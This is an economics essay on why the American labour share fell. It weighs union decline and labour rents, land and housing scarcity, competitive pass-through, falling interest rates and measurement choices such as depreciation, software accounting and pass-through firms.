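Stansbury and Summers argue that power within firms shifted from workers to shareholders. Many workers used to earn more than a similar job elsewhere would have paid, because a union bargained for them or because a profitable employer shared its gains. Economists call this extra pay a labour rent. A firm with an income of 100 might pay its workers 65, of which 5 is rent. If it stops paying the rent, the labour share falls from 65% to 60% and profit rises by 5, with no change in prices, output or machinery.

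About a third of American private-sector workers belonged to unions in the 1950s, compared with 24% in 1973 and 6% in 2019. Stansbury and Summers used a large household survey to compare the wages of workers with similar education, occupations and other characteristics. Union members earned about 23% more than comparable workers in 1982 and about 16% more in 2019. The wage advantage of working for a large firm shrank by about a third, and so did the pay differences between industries. Combining these changes, Stansbury and Summers estimate that labour rents fell from 12% of net income in companies outside finance in the early 1980s to 6% in the 2010s, which is more than enough to explain the fall in those companies' net labour share.

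Among 51 industries from 1987 to 2016, those with larger falls in labour rents also had larger falls in the labour share and larger increases in profitability. Labour rents predicted these changes better than the concentration of sales did. There is also some direct evidence that workers' gains come out of share prices. Stansbury and Summers cite a study by David Lee and Alexandre Mas, who found that companies lose stock-market value after their workers unionise.

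Stansbury and Summers argue against the market-power view mainly by pointing to unemployment. Firms that gain power over customers restrict output and raise prices, which should mean fewer jobs and more inflation. If workers lose bargaining power and labour becomes cheaper, firms should hire more. American unemployment was at or below 4% from May 2018 to February 2020, and inflation stayed low. They also show that data on profits and income shares cannot distinguish the two explanations. Using a model that explained those data by a rise in markups from 7% to 15%, they fitted the data equally well by holding markups constant and reducing workers' power.

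In a comment published with their paper, Steven Davis accepts that the typical worker lost rents but doubts that owners received all of those rents. The estimate gives every worker equal weight, and the survey records high earnings poorly. The top 1% of earners received about 15% of all wages in 2016, roughly double their share in 1980. If managers and finance professionals gained rents while others lost them, some of the money stayed in the labour share.

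Davis also thinks automation helped weaken workers. Production jobs in manufacturing, many of them unionised, fell from 16.3% of American jobs outside farming in 1977 to 6% in 2016, largely because of automation and foreign competition. He calculates that this shift alone accounts for 17 to 25% of the fall in private-sector union membership. Cheap cameras and tracking software may also have reduced workers' rents, because employers who can watch their workers have less need to pay them extra for effort. Stansbury and Summers had already argued against this kind of explanation, on the grounds that unionisation fell at similar rates in industries with very different exposure to technology and trade, and fell much further in the United States than in many countries with the same technology.

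Christina Patterson, the other commentator, points to tax records in which pay differences between firms barely changed from 1980 to 2013. She suggests that low-skilled workers moved to employers with little profit to share. A technology company that once employed its own cleaners may now hire a cleaning contractor, so the cleaners no longer share in its profits, even if the company shares as much with its remaining staff as before. More power to bargain with the contractor would then recover little of what the cleaners lost.

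## The case that land and housing took the gains

Automation and weak bargaining both affect what employers pay. On the land-scarcity view, workers may receive their full share of a productivity gain and then pay most of it to the people who own the land they live on. The reasoning is that when production becomes cheaper, the gain goes to whoever owns what is hardest to get more of. In the 100-task example, workers' labor was the scarcest, but if well-placed land is scarcer still, the gain passes to landowners.

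### Ricardo and George

The English economist David Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), defined rent narrowly, as payment for the "original and indestructible powers of the soil". If two neighbouring farms have equally good soil but one also has barns and drains, the improved farm lets for more. Ricardo counted the difference as a return on the money spent on the improvements. The same distinction separates land rent from the return on a building.

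Ricardo imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters (an old measure of grain) of corn for the same outlay. While farmers need only the best land, nobody pays rent. Once the population grows enough to need the second grade, a farmer does equally well working it rent-free or paying 10 quarters to use the best land, so competition sets the rent of the best land at 10. When farmers turn to the third grade, the rent rises to 20 on the best land and 10 on the second grade, although the landowners have done nothing. Ricardo concluded that landlords can charge high rents because corn is expensive, and that corn would cost just as much if they charged nothing.

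He blamed rising rents mainly on population growth. In 1879 the American journalist Henry George argued in *Progress and Poverty* that labour-saving machines would raise rents even if the population never grew. People's wants expand with their means, he reasoned, so they use machines to produce more instead of working less, which takes more land. One of his examples was a rich man in his city who had once boiled his own beans and now had a town house filling a whole block and two or three country estates.

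George's chapter *The Effect of Improvements in the Arts Upon the Distribution of Wealth* gives an example in which the worst land in use yields 20, just enough to cover ordinary wages and interest, so it earns no rent. Land that yields 30 earns 10 in rent. An invention then lets people produce the same amount with a tenth less labour and capital. Land that used to yield 18 now yields 20, and displaced workers will accept the old wage to work it. The better land now yields 33.3, of which labour and capital still get 20, so its rent rises to 13.3 and its owner gets the entire gain.

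George acknowledged that the result depends on how much land lies just below the margin. If land that used to yield 19 can employ everyone whom the invention displaced, labour and capital on the better farm receive 21.1 and the landowner 12.2. If such land runs out early, the margin falls below 18 and workers end up worse off than before the invention. George also made an exception for monopolies. While a railway's charges stay high, its owners keep the benefit, and land values rise only as the charges come down. If invention went so far that machines did all the work, wages and interest would be nothing, and "rent would take everything".

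George's historical evidence was weaker than his logic. He noted that English farm rents were 120 times as high in money as 500 years earlier, or 14 times as high measured in wheat, and that cooks in San Francisco earned 500 dollars a month during the gold rush, when anyone could dig on unclaimed land. Neither fact establishes his claim that wages "cannot increase", and American wages have since risen several times over after inflation. The American economist Francis Walker, in *Henry George's Social Fallacies* (1883), objected that even John Stuart Mill, who regarded rent as a drain on the state, never supposed that it would absorb the whole gain in productive power. This history is consistent with a milder claim, that landowners receive part of each gain and that their share depends on how easily people can find more land or manage with less.

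### Productive cities

The modern version of the argument is more about cities than farms. Economists call it spatial equilibrium, and Sherwin Rosen and Jennifer Roback worked out the standard model around 1980. Suppose workers in every city earn 100 and pay 30 in rent. Firms in one city then become more productive and raise pay to 110. Workers elsewhere want to move there, so they bid for homes. How much rents rise depends on whether developers can build more homes in that city.

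| | Before | City blocks building | Building is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Rent | 30 | 38 | 31 |
| Left after rent | 70 | 72 | 79 |

If the city blocks building, newcomers can only outbid the people already there, and landlords collect 8 of the extra 10. If builders can add homes, tenants keep 9. If nobody minded moving and no one could build at all, rent would rise to 40 and tenants in the productive city would be no better off than anyone else. In practice some people would rather stay near their families, so the bidding stops before rent gets that high. If nobody were willing to move, rent would stay at 30 and workers would keep the whole raise, however strict the planning rules.

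Workers who already owned their homes escape the higher rent. Tenants and later buyers pay it.

The labour share need not change in the table's example. If firms in the productive city pay workers 65% of their income before and after, their income per worker still rises from about 154 to 169. This separates the land view from the other two, in which owners gain because firms pay workers a smaller share of their income. In the land view, workers lose through higher rents after they are paid. Consumer prices include housing costs, so higher rents reduce measured real pay and widen the gap between consumer prices and the prices of what firms make. Higher rents would also lower the labour share for the whole economy, because national accounts count housing rent as income. If owners receive all of that rent, the share in the example falls from 54.4% to 53.1% where the city blocks building, and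 rises to 54.9% where building is easy.

Rents in other cities complicate the argument, because people who move to a productive city free up homes in the places they leave. In a simple model, two cities are the same size and equally easy to build in, and workers move freely between them. If wages rise by 10 in one city, rent rises by 5 there and falls by 5 in the other. Workers in both cities are 5 better off, and landowners as a group gain nothing. Landowners as a group gain only if the productive city is harder to build in than the places people leave. That is plausible for San Francisco or New York, but houses last for decades, so rents drop in cities that lose people.

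In *Estimating Who Benefits from Productivity Growth* (2019), Hornbeck and Moretti similarly conclude that homeowners' gains in some American manufacturing cities come largely at the expense of homeowners in others. They still think the division between labour and land may matter more for living standards than that between labour and capital, because housing and other local goods make up most of what workers consume. They present this as a revival of Ricardo's concern.

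### Wealth without new capital

Gains that never reached workers could also raise land prices. Shareholders who profit from automation, or from a monopoly, may use the money to bid against each other for houses in the best places. In *New Theoretical Perspectives on the Distribution of Income and Wealth among Individuals* (2015), the economist Joseph Stiglitz uses the French Riviera as an example of a positional good, something people want partly because others cannot have it. As the rich get richer, they compete harder for the same coastline, and its price rises without the economy producing more.

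Stiglitz argues that land accounts for much of the rise in wealth relative to income in the United States and other rich countries. Matthew Rognlie's work on land scarcity also bears on this point. Stiglitz distinguishes wealth, the market value of everything people own, from capital, the machines and buildings that help produce output. A factory's price cannot stay far above its building cost for long, because someone will build another, but this limit does not apply to coastal land because nobody can make more of it.

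Suppose an economy has an income of 100 a year, capital worth 300, and land that earns 10 a year in rent. If investors require a 5% return, the land is worth 200, and total wealth is 5 times yearly income. If bidding then raises the land rent to 12, the land is worth 240 and total wealth is 540. Even if the extra rent counts in full as income, the ratio of wealth to income rises to about 5.3 without any new investment, because each extra unit of land rent adds 1 to yearly income and 20 to wealth. A fall in the required return would also raise the ratio.

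Rising land values do not necessarily hurt workers. Stiglitz points out that higher villa prices mainly affect other rich people who want villas, so inequality measured in money may overstate inequality in consumption. Workers do lose if they rent from the same landowners, or if rising land values displace investment. People whose property appreciates may feel they have saved enough and invest less in machines. That would lower capital per worker, and wages with it, while measured wealth kept rising.

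Banks can start the same process by lending against land. The loans push up its price, and the higher price lets banks lend more. In one of Stiglitz's models, additional credit makes landowners richer without changing the capital stock or wages.

That model makes Stiglitz hard to cite in support of the automation story, because land prices rise in it without any improvement in technology. Growing land wealth alone is therefore poor evidence that landowners captured productivity gains. He also admits that his account of credit-driven land booms cannot explain why workers' pay fell while average productivity rose. The land view would have more direct support from evidence that rents rose where productivity and pay rose, and that building rules determined how much rents rose.

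### Can people do without land?

Landowners can keep taking a large share of each gain only if the economy cannot easily use less land. Ricardo saw this in farming. If farmers learn to feed their sheep on turnips grown in rotation with corn, they need fewer fields, so the worst ones go out of use and rents fall until the population grows enough to need them again. A better plough saves labour but no land, and he thought it need not lower rent measured in corn.

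Modern economists frame the question using the elasticity of substitution, this time between land and everything else. Suppose landowners receive 20% of an economy's income, and technology then doubles the productivity of every input except land. With an elasticity of 1.25, output rises by 75% and land rent by 57%, so landowners' share of income falls to about 18% and they receive only 15% of the gain. With an elasticity of 0.5, land rent almost triples, landowners' share rises to a third, and they receive more than half of the gain. George's conclusion holds only in something like the second case.

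The available estimates suggest that the elasticity is above one. *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation* (2023) cites property estimates of 1.16 for homes and 1.39 for commercial buildings in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and around 1.25 in Chicago and Berlin. If the elasticity stays above one while other inputs keep growing faster than land, land's share of income eventually shrinks towards zero. According to *Land and Infinite Debt Rollover* (2025), this happens in the standard model only if the elasticity exceeds one. Farming's declining share of national income is consistent with this. Stiglitz adds that even when the elasticity is below one, expensive land gives inventors more reason to find ways to use less of it.

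Defenders of the land view can answer that these figures describe how builders combine plots with labour and materials when they are free to do so. A developer who faces a height limit cannot build above it, however expensive the plot becomes. The elasticities also apply only to constructing buildings, not to the whole economy. If households barely cut back when housing becomes more expensive, more of their spending goes to it, and landowners' share can rise even though builders use land sparingly.

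Another reply, *Unbalanced Growth and Land Overvaluation*, accepts the high elasticity but looks at prices. It proves that when the elasticity exceeds one and labour productivity grows faster than land productivity, land must sell for more than its future rents are worth today. Savers with growing incomes need somewhere to put their money, so land prices rise with incomes while rents lag behind. If other inputs grow by 2% a year and the elasticity is 1.25, rents grow by about 1.6% a year in the long run. If land prices kept pace with incomes, the ratio of price to rent would be about 22% higher after fifty years.

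This explanation supports the claim that the gains went into property prices, but not the claim that they went into property income. Landowners gain as the market value of their property rises, but the money comes from later buyers' savings, and the rent tenants pay falls as a share of economic output.

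## The case that pay kept up and lower interest rates lifted prices

The automation, market-power and land accounts all assume that workers failed to keep a gain. Two other arguments don't depend on that assumption. The first is that competition gave most of the gain to workers and consumers, through higher pay and lower prices. The second is that asset prices rose mainly because investors accepted lower returns, which could happen without anyone losing pay. Commentators often combine the two, but either could be true without the other. For example, falling interest rates could explain the whole rise in asset prices even if pay had lagged badly.

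### How competition passes gains on

Suppose a baker earns 30 dollars an hour and makes 10 loaves an hour, so each loaf costs 3 dollars in labour. A new oven doubles output and cuts that cost to 1.50 dollars. The first bakery to buy the oven can keep its old price and take the savings as profit. Once its rivals have the oven too, they undercut each other until the price only covers wages, flour and the oven. Bakers still earn 30 dollars an hour, because that is what other jobs pay, but everyone's wage now buys more bread. If most industries improve like this, real pay rises across the economy.

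In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total value their innovations create for society. He reasoned that if innovators keep part of a cost saving, prices fall by less than costs, so profits should rise when productivity grows quickly and fall again as imitators catch up. Using data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the gain, and he judged that this share shrank by about 20% a year.

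Those two numbers roughly reproduce the result. If an innovation is worth 100 dollars a year to society forever, the innovator gets 7 dollars in the first year, 5.60 in the second and about 2.30 in the sixth. With future years discounted at 9%, the innovator's income is worth about 2.2% of the innovation's total value to society.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, relies on this estimate. ITIF's *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* argues that high profits on successful products also have to pay for the failures. For example, only 13.8% of drugs that enter clinical trials win approval. The paper argues that consumers still gain the most.

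Nordhaus's figure is an average over the whole economy, and his data end in 2001. It is also sensitive to how quickly imitators catch up. A firm that kept 20% of the gain at first and lost only 5% of that share each year would capture about 13% of the total, six times Nordhaus's figure. Some of today's largest firms may be in that position, because their products become more useful as more people join, or because they can buy a rival before it grows. De Loecker and colleagues found that the highest markups rose sharply while the median stayed flat, which is a reason to doubt that an average describes these firms.

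The figure is hard to use against the automation account for a second reason. If productivity grows by 2% a year, Nordhaus's numbers imply that innovators' profits at any moment are about 0.7% of output. Barkai's estimate of pure profit rose by 13.5% of income in thirty years. Either most of what Barkai measured was not a reward for innovation, or innovators now keep far more than they did. In the model of Moll and colleagues, owners gain because automation raises the return on all capital, even if the inventor of a machine keeps nothing. Nordhaus did not set out to measure that effect.

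### Pay and productivity on the same terms

The economists who say that pay kept up think the apparent gap between pay and productivity comes from comparing unlike things. Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist who had chaired President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, argued that a competitive firm hires until the last hour of work adds as much to its sales as it costs. The employer compares pay with the price of what the firm sells, not the price of the worker's groceries. Feldstein therefore counted benefits such as health insurance as pay and used one price index for both pay and output.

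Using those measures, Feldstein (2008), in *Did Wages Reflect Growth in Productivity?*, found that hourly compensation grew about as fast as productivity from 1970 to 2006. Employees received 66% of national income in 1970 and 64% in 2006. The 1970 share was high compared with the 1960s average of 62%, and his data stop before most of the recent fall in the labour share.

Strain (2019), in *The Link Between Wages and Productivity Is Strong*, makes a similar case but subtracts depreciation from output, because depreciation is nobody's income. *Four Shocking Truths About the American Economy*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, the free-market think tank where Strain works, shows his chart beside the familiar one in which pay falls far behind productivity. In Strain's chart, pay and productivity move together for decades, with a modest gap since 2000.

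ITIF's *No, Automation Is Not Causing a Decline in Workers' Share of Income*, a reply to a magazine article that drew on Acemoglu and Restrepo, puts the net labour share at a roughly constant 70%. Between 2006 and 2017 it fell by only 0.25 percentage points, and the share going to profits did not change. The share going to rental income, including imputed rent, rose by 2.4 points, which ITIF blames mainly on local limits on building. ITIF adds that if firms were automating too much, productivity growth and unemployment should both have been higher.

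These figures support the first half of ITIF's claim better than the second. If rent gained 2.4 points in those years while labour lost a quarter of a point and profits lost nothing, nearly all of that gain must have come from other kinds of income, such as interest or the earnings of the self-employed, and very little from workers' share. The productivity test is also weak, because in Acemoglu and Restrepo's account the automation that hurts workers most barely raises productivity.

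The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank close to the trade unions, raises a different objection. It accepts that average pay has not lagged very far behind productivity. Its complaint is about the pay of production and non-supervisory workers, who make up 80% of the private-sector workforce. In its view, pay for chief executives and finance professionals has held up the average.

EPI was responding to Stansbury and Summers's *Productivity and Pay* (2017), which asked the narrower question of whether typical pay grows faster when productivity does. They found that an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in median pay. The gap between productivity and pay could still have widened if some other force was holding typical pay down throughout. They also found no strong evidence that the gap widened fastest when productivity grew fastest,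 as it should have if new technology had opened it. But this test would miss a technology that takes over tasks with little gain in productivity.

### What a lower discount rate does to a price

The argument about interest rates needs no view on any of this. If an asset's income grows at a steady rate for ever, its price is:

price = next year's income ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

An asset that will pay 5 next year, with the payment growing by 1% a year, is worth 5 ÷ 0.05, or 100, at a discount rate of 6%, where 0.05 is the discount rate minus the growth rate. At 4% it is worth 5 ÷ 0.03, or about 167. The payments, output and wages are the same in both cases. Spread over thirty years, the increase in price would add about 1.7% a year to the price's growth, so the price would rise faster than a wage that grew by 1% a year.

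| Growth of income | Price at 6% | Price at 4% | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83 | 125 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 167 | 67% |
| 3% | 167 | 500 | 200% |

The effect is larger when more of the income lies far in the future. A machine that paid the same 5, growing by 1%, but wore out after ten years would rise in value by only about 10% from the same fall in the discount rate. This helps explain why the prices of land and shares in fast-growing companies could rise sharply while equipment prices did not.

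A fall in interest rates does not always produce such gains, because the effect depends on why rates fell. The discount rate on a risky asset is the interest rate on safe bonds plus a risk premium. If the safe rate drops by 2 points and the premium rises by 2, as it roughly would on Karabarbounis and Neiman's preferred reading, the price stays at 100. It also stays at 100 if the discount rate falls from 6% to 5% because everyone expects growth to fall from 1% to zero.

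### Why rates fell

Economists usually discuss the long decline in interest rates in terms of the natural rate of interest (r∗), the inflation-adjusted rate that would keep the economy at its normal level of activity. The usual estimates of r∗ for the United States fell steadily after 1980. Guvenen (2021), in a commentary for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, notes that interest rates fell worldwide, on debt ranging from short-term bills to ten-year government bonds.

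Slower growth is the simplest possible explanation for the fall in interest rates, and the one that would raise asset prices least. Mian, Straub and Sufi, in *What Explains the Decline in r∗?*, doubt that it was the main cause. In the standard method of estimating r∗, growth accounts for only about a quarter of the decline before the 2008 financial crisis and about a third after it. The rest is a residual, which they interpret as a greater willingness to save.

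Ageing could have produced that willingness. The large generation born between 1945 and 1964 reached middle age, when people save most, around the time rates were falling. Using surveys of American households, Mian and colleagues multiplied each age group's saving rate in the 1960s and 1970s by the later change in its share of income. They estimated that ageing alone would have raised private saving by only about 0.6% of national income. People may also save more because they expect longer retirements, but that should have raised saving across the income scale, and saving fell among the bottom 90%.

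A different version of the ageing argument holds up better against this test. The Overshoot's newsletter article *Inequality, Interest Rates, Aging, and the Role of Central Banks* presents the work of Adrien Auclert, Hannes Malmberg, Frédéric Martenet and Matthew Rognlie as complementary to that of Mian and colleagues. Auclert and colleagues start from how much wealth people hold at each age. Older people hold more, so as a country ages, demand for wealth rises relative to income and returns fall. Mian and colleagues object that older Americans are so wealthy partly because asset prices rose during their working lives, so some of the supposed cause of falling returns is actually a result of them.

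Demand for safe assets is another explanation for lower interest rates. In 2005 Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, described a "global saving glut" in which countries such as China and the oil exporters put their surpluses into American bonds. After 2008, new rules also required banks to hold more safe assets. This demand pushes down the yield on government bonds but may not lower the return that investors want from shares, so it explains low government borrowing costs better than high share prices.

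### When inequality lowers the rate

Mian and colleagues favour saving by the rich as the explanation for lower interest rates, which would make the income shift a cause of higher asset prices. In the 1960s and 1970s, the tenth of households with the highest incomes within each generation saved about 25% of their income, against 8% for the next four tenths and 3% for the bottom half. By 1995 to 2019, the top tenth's share of income had grown by 11.8 percentage points. At the old saving rate, that would raise their yearly saving by 3.0% of national income (25% of 11.8). The actual increase was 3.3%, equal to 37% of all private saving in the later period.

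Total private saving nevertheless fell. One group's saving must finance investment, lending abroad, government borrowing or other households' spending. American investment did not rise to absorb the extra saving, so, according to this explanation, interest rates fell until others were willing to borrow it, and the bottom 90% saved far less than before. Household wealth still grew faster. From 1963 to 1983 it increased each year by 14.5% of national income, almost entirely through saving. From 1983 to 2019 it increased each year by 18.3% of national income, and nearly half of that came from rising prices of assets households already owned.

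If automation or market power moved income to people who save a quarter of it, that shift caused some of the fall in rates and some of the price gains that came with it. The link is probably partial, because Mian and colleagues rank households by total income, and much of the rise at the top was salaries. If, for illustration, the income shift caused half of a fall in the discount rate from 6% to 4%, and automation caused half of that shift, then automation lowered the rate to 5.5%. In the earlier example, that would raise the price from 100 to about 111, while the full fall to 4% would raise it to 167.

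Their evidence on who saved is strong, but their evidence on how that saving affected interest rates is weaker. Across the years of their surveys, the top tenth's income share explains 74% of the variation in r∗, but any two series that trend for decades will fit each other well. Rates also fell in Japan and France, where top incomes rose much less, though saving elsewhere could have lowered rates there because investors can move savings across borders. Automation may also raise returns, as in Moll and colleagues' model, and theory alone doesn't determine whether that effect is larger than the downward pressure from saving.

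### Rates since 2022

Mian and colleagues wrote in 2021 that with inequality still so high, it was no surprise that markets expected rates to stay low. Rates then rose sharply. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds, which is close to a pure real interest rate, averaged 2.29% in January 2003 and −1.07% in August 2021, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis (FRED, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*). By October 2026 it was 2.78%, the highest since November 2008.

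Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in ordinary ten-year yields since February came from a higher real rate, not from inflation. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models and traces much of the increase to investors expecting higher short-term rates (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026).

If investors had added the whole increase since August 2021 to their discount rate, the asset worth 167 at 4% would now be worth about 73. Asset prices have not fallen nearly that much. In May the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) still put the ratios of share prices to profits and of house prices to rents in the upper part of their historical ranges. Both ratios remained high in the Federal Reserve's November report, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

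The simplest version of the interest-rate view, that prices follow the current bond yield, therefore looks wrong. A version based on long-run rates could still be right, because buyers of shares and houses care about rates over decades and may never have believed that a yield of −1% would last. The drop in yields between 2003 and 2021 has reversed completely, but the larger decline since the 1980s has not.

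Lower risk premiums and expectations of faster growth may also have held share prices up. The premium that investors require for owning shares was well below its average in the Federal Reserve's May report, which offsets part of the rise in safe rates. Higher growth can also offset a higher discount rate. In the earlier table, an asset with a 6% discount rate and 3% growth is worth the same 167 as one with a 4% rate and 1% growth. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, warns that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations for AI-related firms". To the extent that those expectations have replaced low rates in supporting prices, investors are paying for profits from automation that companies have yet to earn.

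The reversal in rates is also evidence about why they fell. Economists who blamed the baby boom expected rates to rise as that generation retired and stopped saving, and the timing fits their explanation. It fits less well with the idea that inequality was the dominant force, since the labour share kept falling to its record low while real yields climbed. Heavy investment could explain why rates rose despite this inequality, because it gives the savings of the rich something to finance. Yicai reports that companies had issued more than 680 billion dollars of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with 130 billion in all of 2023. If that borrowing is helping to raise rates, AI is now raising the return on capital, as it does in Moll and colleagues' model, and lowering the price of every asset whose income it does not increase.

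## How far the labour share fell and pay lagged productivity

The official American labour share, which covers nonfarm businesses, peaked at 66.2% in the last quarter of 1960, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). It was still 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), but only 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 52.7% for the third quarter, a record low. The 0.1-point drop from the second quarter means little, because the bureau revised its second-quarter pay figures between the two releases.

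On these numbers, the share fell by 2.3 points in the forty years before 2000 and by 11.2 points in the twenty-six years after. If workers still received 63.9% of today's output, average hourly pay would be about 21% higher. But the share was temporarily high in early 2000, so starting there makes the later fall look larger. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attribute about half of the share's rise and fall between 1998 and 2003 to a few industries in technology and investment banking. Technology firms then paid many of their staff partly in stock options. Multi-year averages are steadier. The share averaged 64.6% from 1948 to 1987 and 58.3% from 2010 to 2012, and the blog Conversable Economist (2024) puts the usual level since then at around 57%.

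The decline began later than many accounts suggest. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2026) reports that the US labour share stayed near 63% through the late twentieth century and began a sustained fall only in the early 2000s. American share prices began their long rise in the early 1980s, so a falling official labour share contributed little to that rise for about the first two decades.

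The labour share also moves with the business cycle. It usually rises in a recession, falls in the recovery and rises again late in the expansion, but it barely rose late in the expansions that followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008. The New York Fed economists find that the fall after the pandemic looks more like the older pattern, and that it happened within industries, not because business moved towards industries that employ fewer people. This is compatible with the superstar-firm account, because they divided the economy into only fourteen sectors, so business moving from one retailer to another would count as a change within retail.

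A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, is also at a record low. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). This measure covers the whole economy, including government and housing, and doesn't count any self-employed earnings as pay.

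The level of the labour share depends heavily on how it is measured. In the 2019 national accounts, as set out in Karabarbounis's *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2023), employees received 53% of gross domestic product. His preferred measure, which leaves out production taxes and the income of the self-employed, puts the share at about 62%. Employees' pay was about 63% of national income after depreciation. None of these figures is wrong, but a comparison over time has to use the same measure throughout, and economists dispute whether the share still fell under other definitions.

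### The income of the self-employed

A taxi driver who owns the car earns something for driving and something for supplying the car, but receives a single sum. The official assumption of equal hourly earnings for the self-employed and employees gives:

labour share = employees' share × (1 + self-employed hours ÷ employees' hours)

The employees' share is what employers pay their staff, divided by all income. The self-employed worked about 14% of all hours in 1948 and 8.5% in 2012. If the employees' share had stayed at 57%, the official labour share would still have dropped from about 66% to 62% because fewer people worked for themselves.

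That drop would be real if the assumption about hourly earnings were right. Elsby and colleagues show that it cannot have been right in the 1980s, when it implied that the self-employed earned a negative return on their capital. In their figures, the official method treated about 83% of self-employed income as pay from 1948 to 1987, but only about 60% from 2010 to 2012. Changes in the work of self-employed people such as plumbers and shopkeepers seem unlikely to explain this fall.

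The official labour share relies on an assumption about how much of self-employed people's income is pay. One alternative assumes that their capital earns the same return as other capital and treats the rest of their income as pay. Another divides their income between pay and capital in the same proportions as everyone else's. Between 1948–87 and 2010–12 the official share fell by 6.4 percentage points, compared with 3.6 on the first alternative and 4.7 on the second. About a third of the official decline therefore came from how the official measure treats the self-employed. The employees' share, which needs no assumption about the self-employed, fell by 3.9 points.

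Karabarbounis also prefers to split self-employed income between labour and capital in the same proportions as income in the rest of the economy, because he sees no reason why production should change when a business becomes a company. Using data to 2022, he still finds that the labour share has fallen by about 7 points since the Second World War.

This correction barely changes the most recent fall. Employees' pay dropped from about 53% of the economy's income in 2019 to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and neither figure includes an estimate of self-employed earnings.

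### Depreciation

American companies have shifted their spending towards computers and software that they must soon replace, so depreciation takes a larger part of gross income than it used to. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-leaning Washington think tank, subtracts depreciation from the income of American corporations in *Actually, the Labor Share Has Not Been Declining* (2024). Workers received 67.7% of what was left in 1947 and 67.8% in 2023.

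The labour share can start and end a period at the same level and still rise and fall in between, and Stansbury and Summers found that the net labour share of companies outside finance fell after the early 1980s. Still, some of what workers lost clearly went to depreciation. In Elsby and colleagues' figures, the employees' share fell by 3.9 points up to 2010–12, while the combined share of rent, interest and depreciation rose by the same amount and the profit share rose by only half a point. According to Conversable Economist's discussion of Matthew Rognlie's work, the net capital share has recovered from a slump in the 1970s more than it has reached new highs, and housing accounts for its long-run rise.

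Karabarbounis defends measuring labour's share of gross income. Statisticians estimate depreciation instead of observing it, so net income contains more error. He also argues that one year's net income is a poor guide to who is better off, because owners' welfare depends on what they can consume in later years too. The net share is the better measure of who could spend the gains, but small movements in it may reflect measurement error.

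The fall in the American labour share up to 2012 was largely matched by rises in rent, interest and depreciation, while the fall since 2019 has been matched much more by profit. Employees' pay fell from 53.2% of gross income in 2019 to 50.4% in the second quarter of 2026. Depreciation took about 16% of output in 2019, on the figures in Karabarbounis's paper, and nearly 17% of gross income in the second quarter of 2026, on DiSalvo and York's. With depreciation subtracted in both years, the employees' share still fell by 2.8 points, from about 63.5% to 60.7%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that profit per unit of output at companies outside finance grew by 18.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while labour cost per unit fell by 0.8%.

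### Software and research

Suppose a company sells goods worth 100, pays its workers 60 and buys software for 10. Under the old accounting rules, the software was an expense like electricity, so the company's income was 90 and its labour share 67%. Under the present rules, the software is an investment, so the company's income is 100 and its labour share 60%, although nobody's pay has changed. American statisticians began treating software this way in 1999 and research in 2013, and they revised the earlier figures to match. As companies spent more on both, the new rules lowered the measured labour share by more each decade.

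Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, find that this change in treatment explains the entire decline in the US labour share over about ninety years. Elsby and colleagues judged that the 2013 revision had little effect on the trend. But their finding covers only the last step of the change, because software was already in their data, and a change in pension accounting partly offset the revision's effect.

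Whether the older treatment is better depends on who benefits from the software. Karabarbounis gives the example of an economy that produces 100 dollars of output. Workers receive 60 dollars and companies 40, of which they reinvest 20 and pay out 20. Leaving investment out of income raises the labour share from 60% to 75%. He thinks this is misleading, because the reinvested 20 dollars will earn future returns for the owners, and because a fall in dividends would change the measure even if production stayed the same.

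The same objection applies to software and research that keep their value. A company that spends its profit on a lasting product is worth more to its shareholders, so leaving that spending out of income would hide the kind of gain that shows up in share prices. Koh and colleagues' argument is stronger for software that lasts a year, because the company must spend another 10 to replace it. Subtracting depreciation removes the same 10, so applying both corrections in full and adding the results would count it twice.

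### Profits that are really pay

A dentist who owns a clinic can often take money out as either salary or profit. Many American owners use a pass-through firm, whose profits are taxed on the owner's personal return. Profit from one common type of pass-through firm is exempt from the payroll taxes on salaries, so owners have a reason to take a small salary and a large profit. The national accounts then record much of the dentist's pay as capital income.

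*The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick, 2022) uses tax records to estimate that the growth of pass-through firms accounts for about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017. Earlier work by the same economists found that profits fell by about three quarters when an owner retired or died young, which is hard to explain unless the profits came mostly from the owner's own work. Counting that income as labour income makes the fall in the national labour share smaller, but the income goes to doctors, lawyers and business owners with high incomes, so it doesn't raise the pay of workers such as cleaners.

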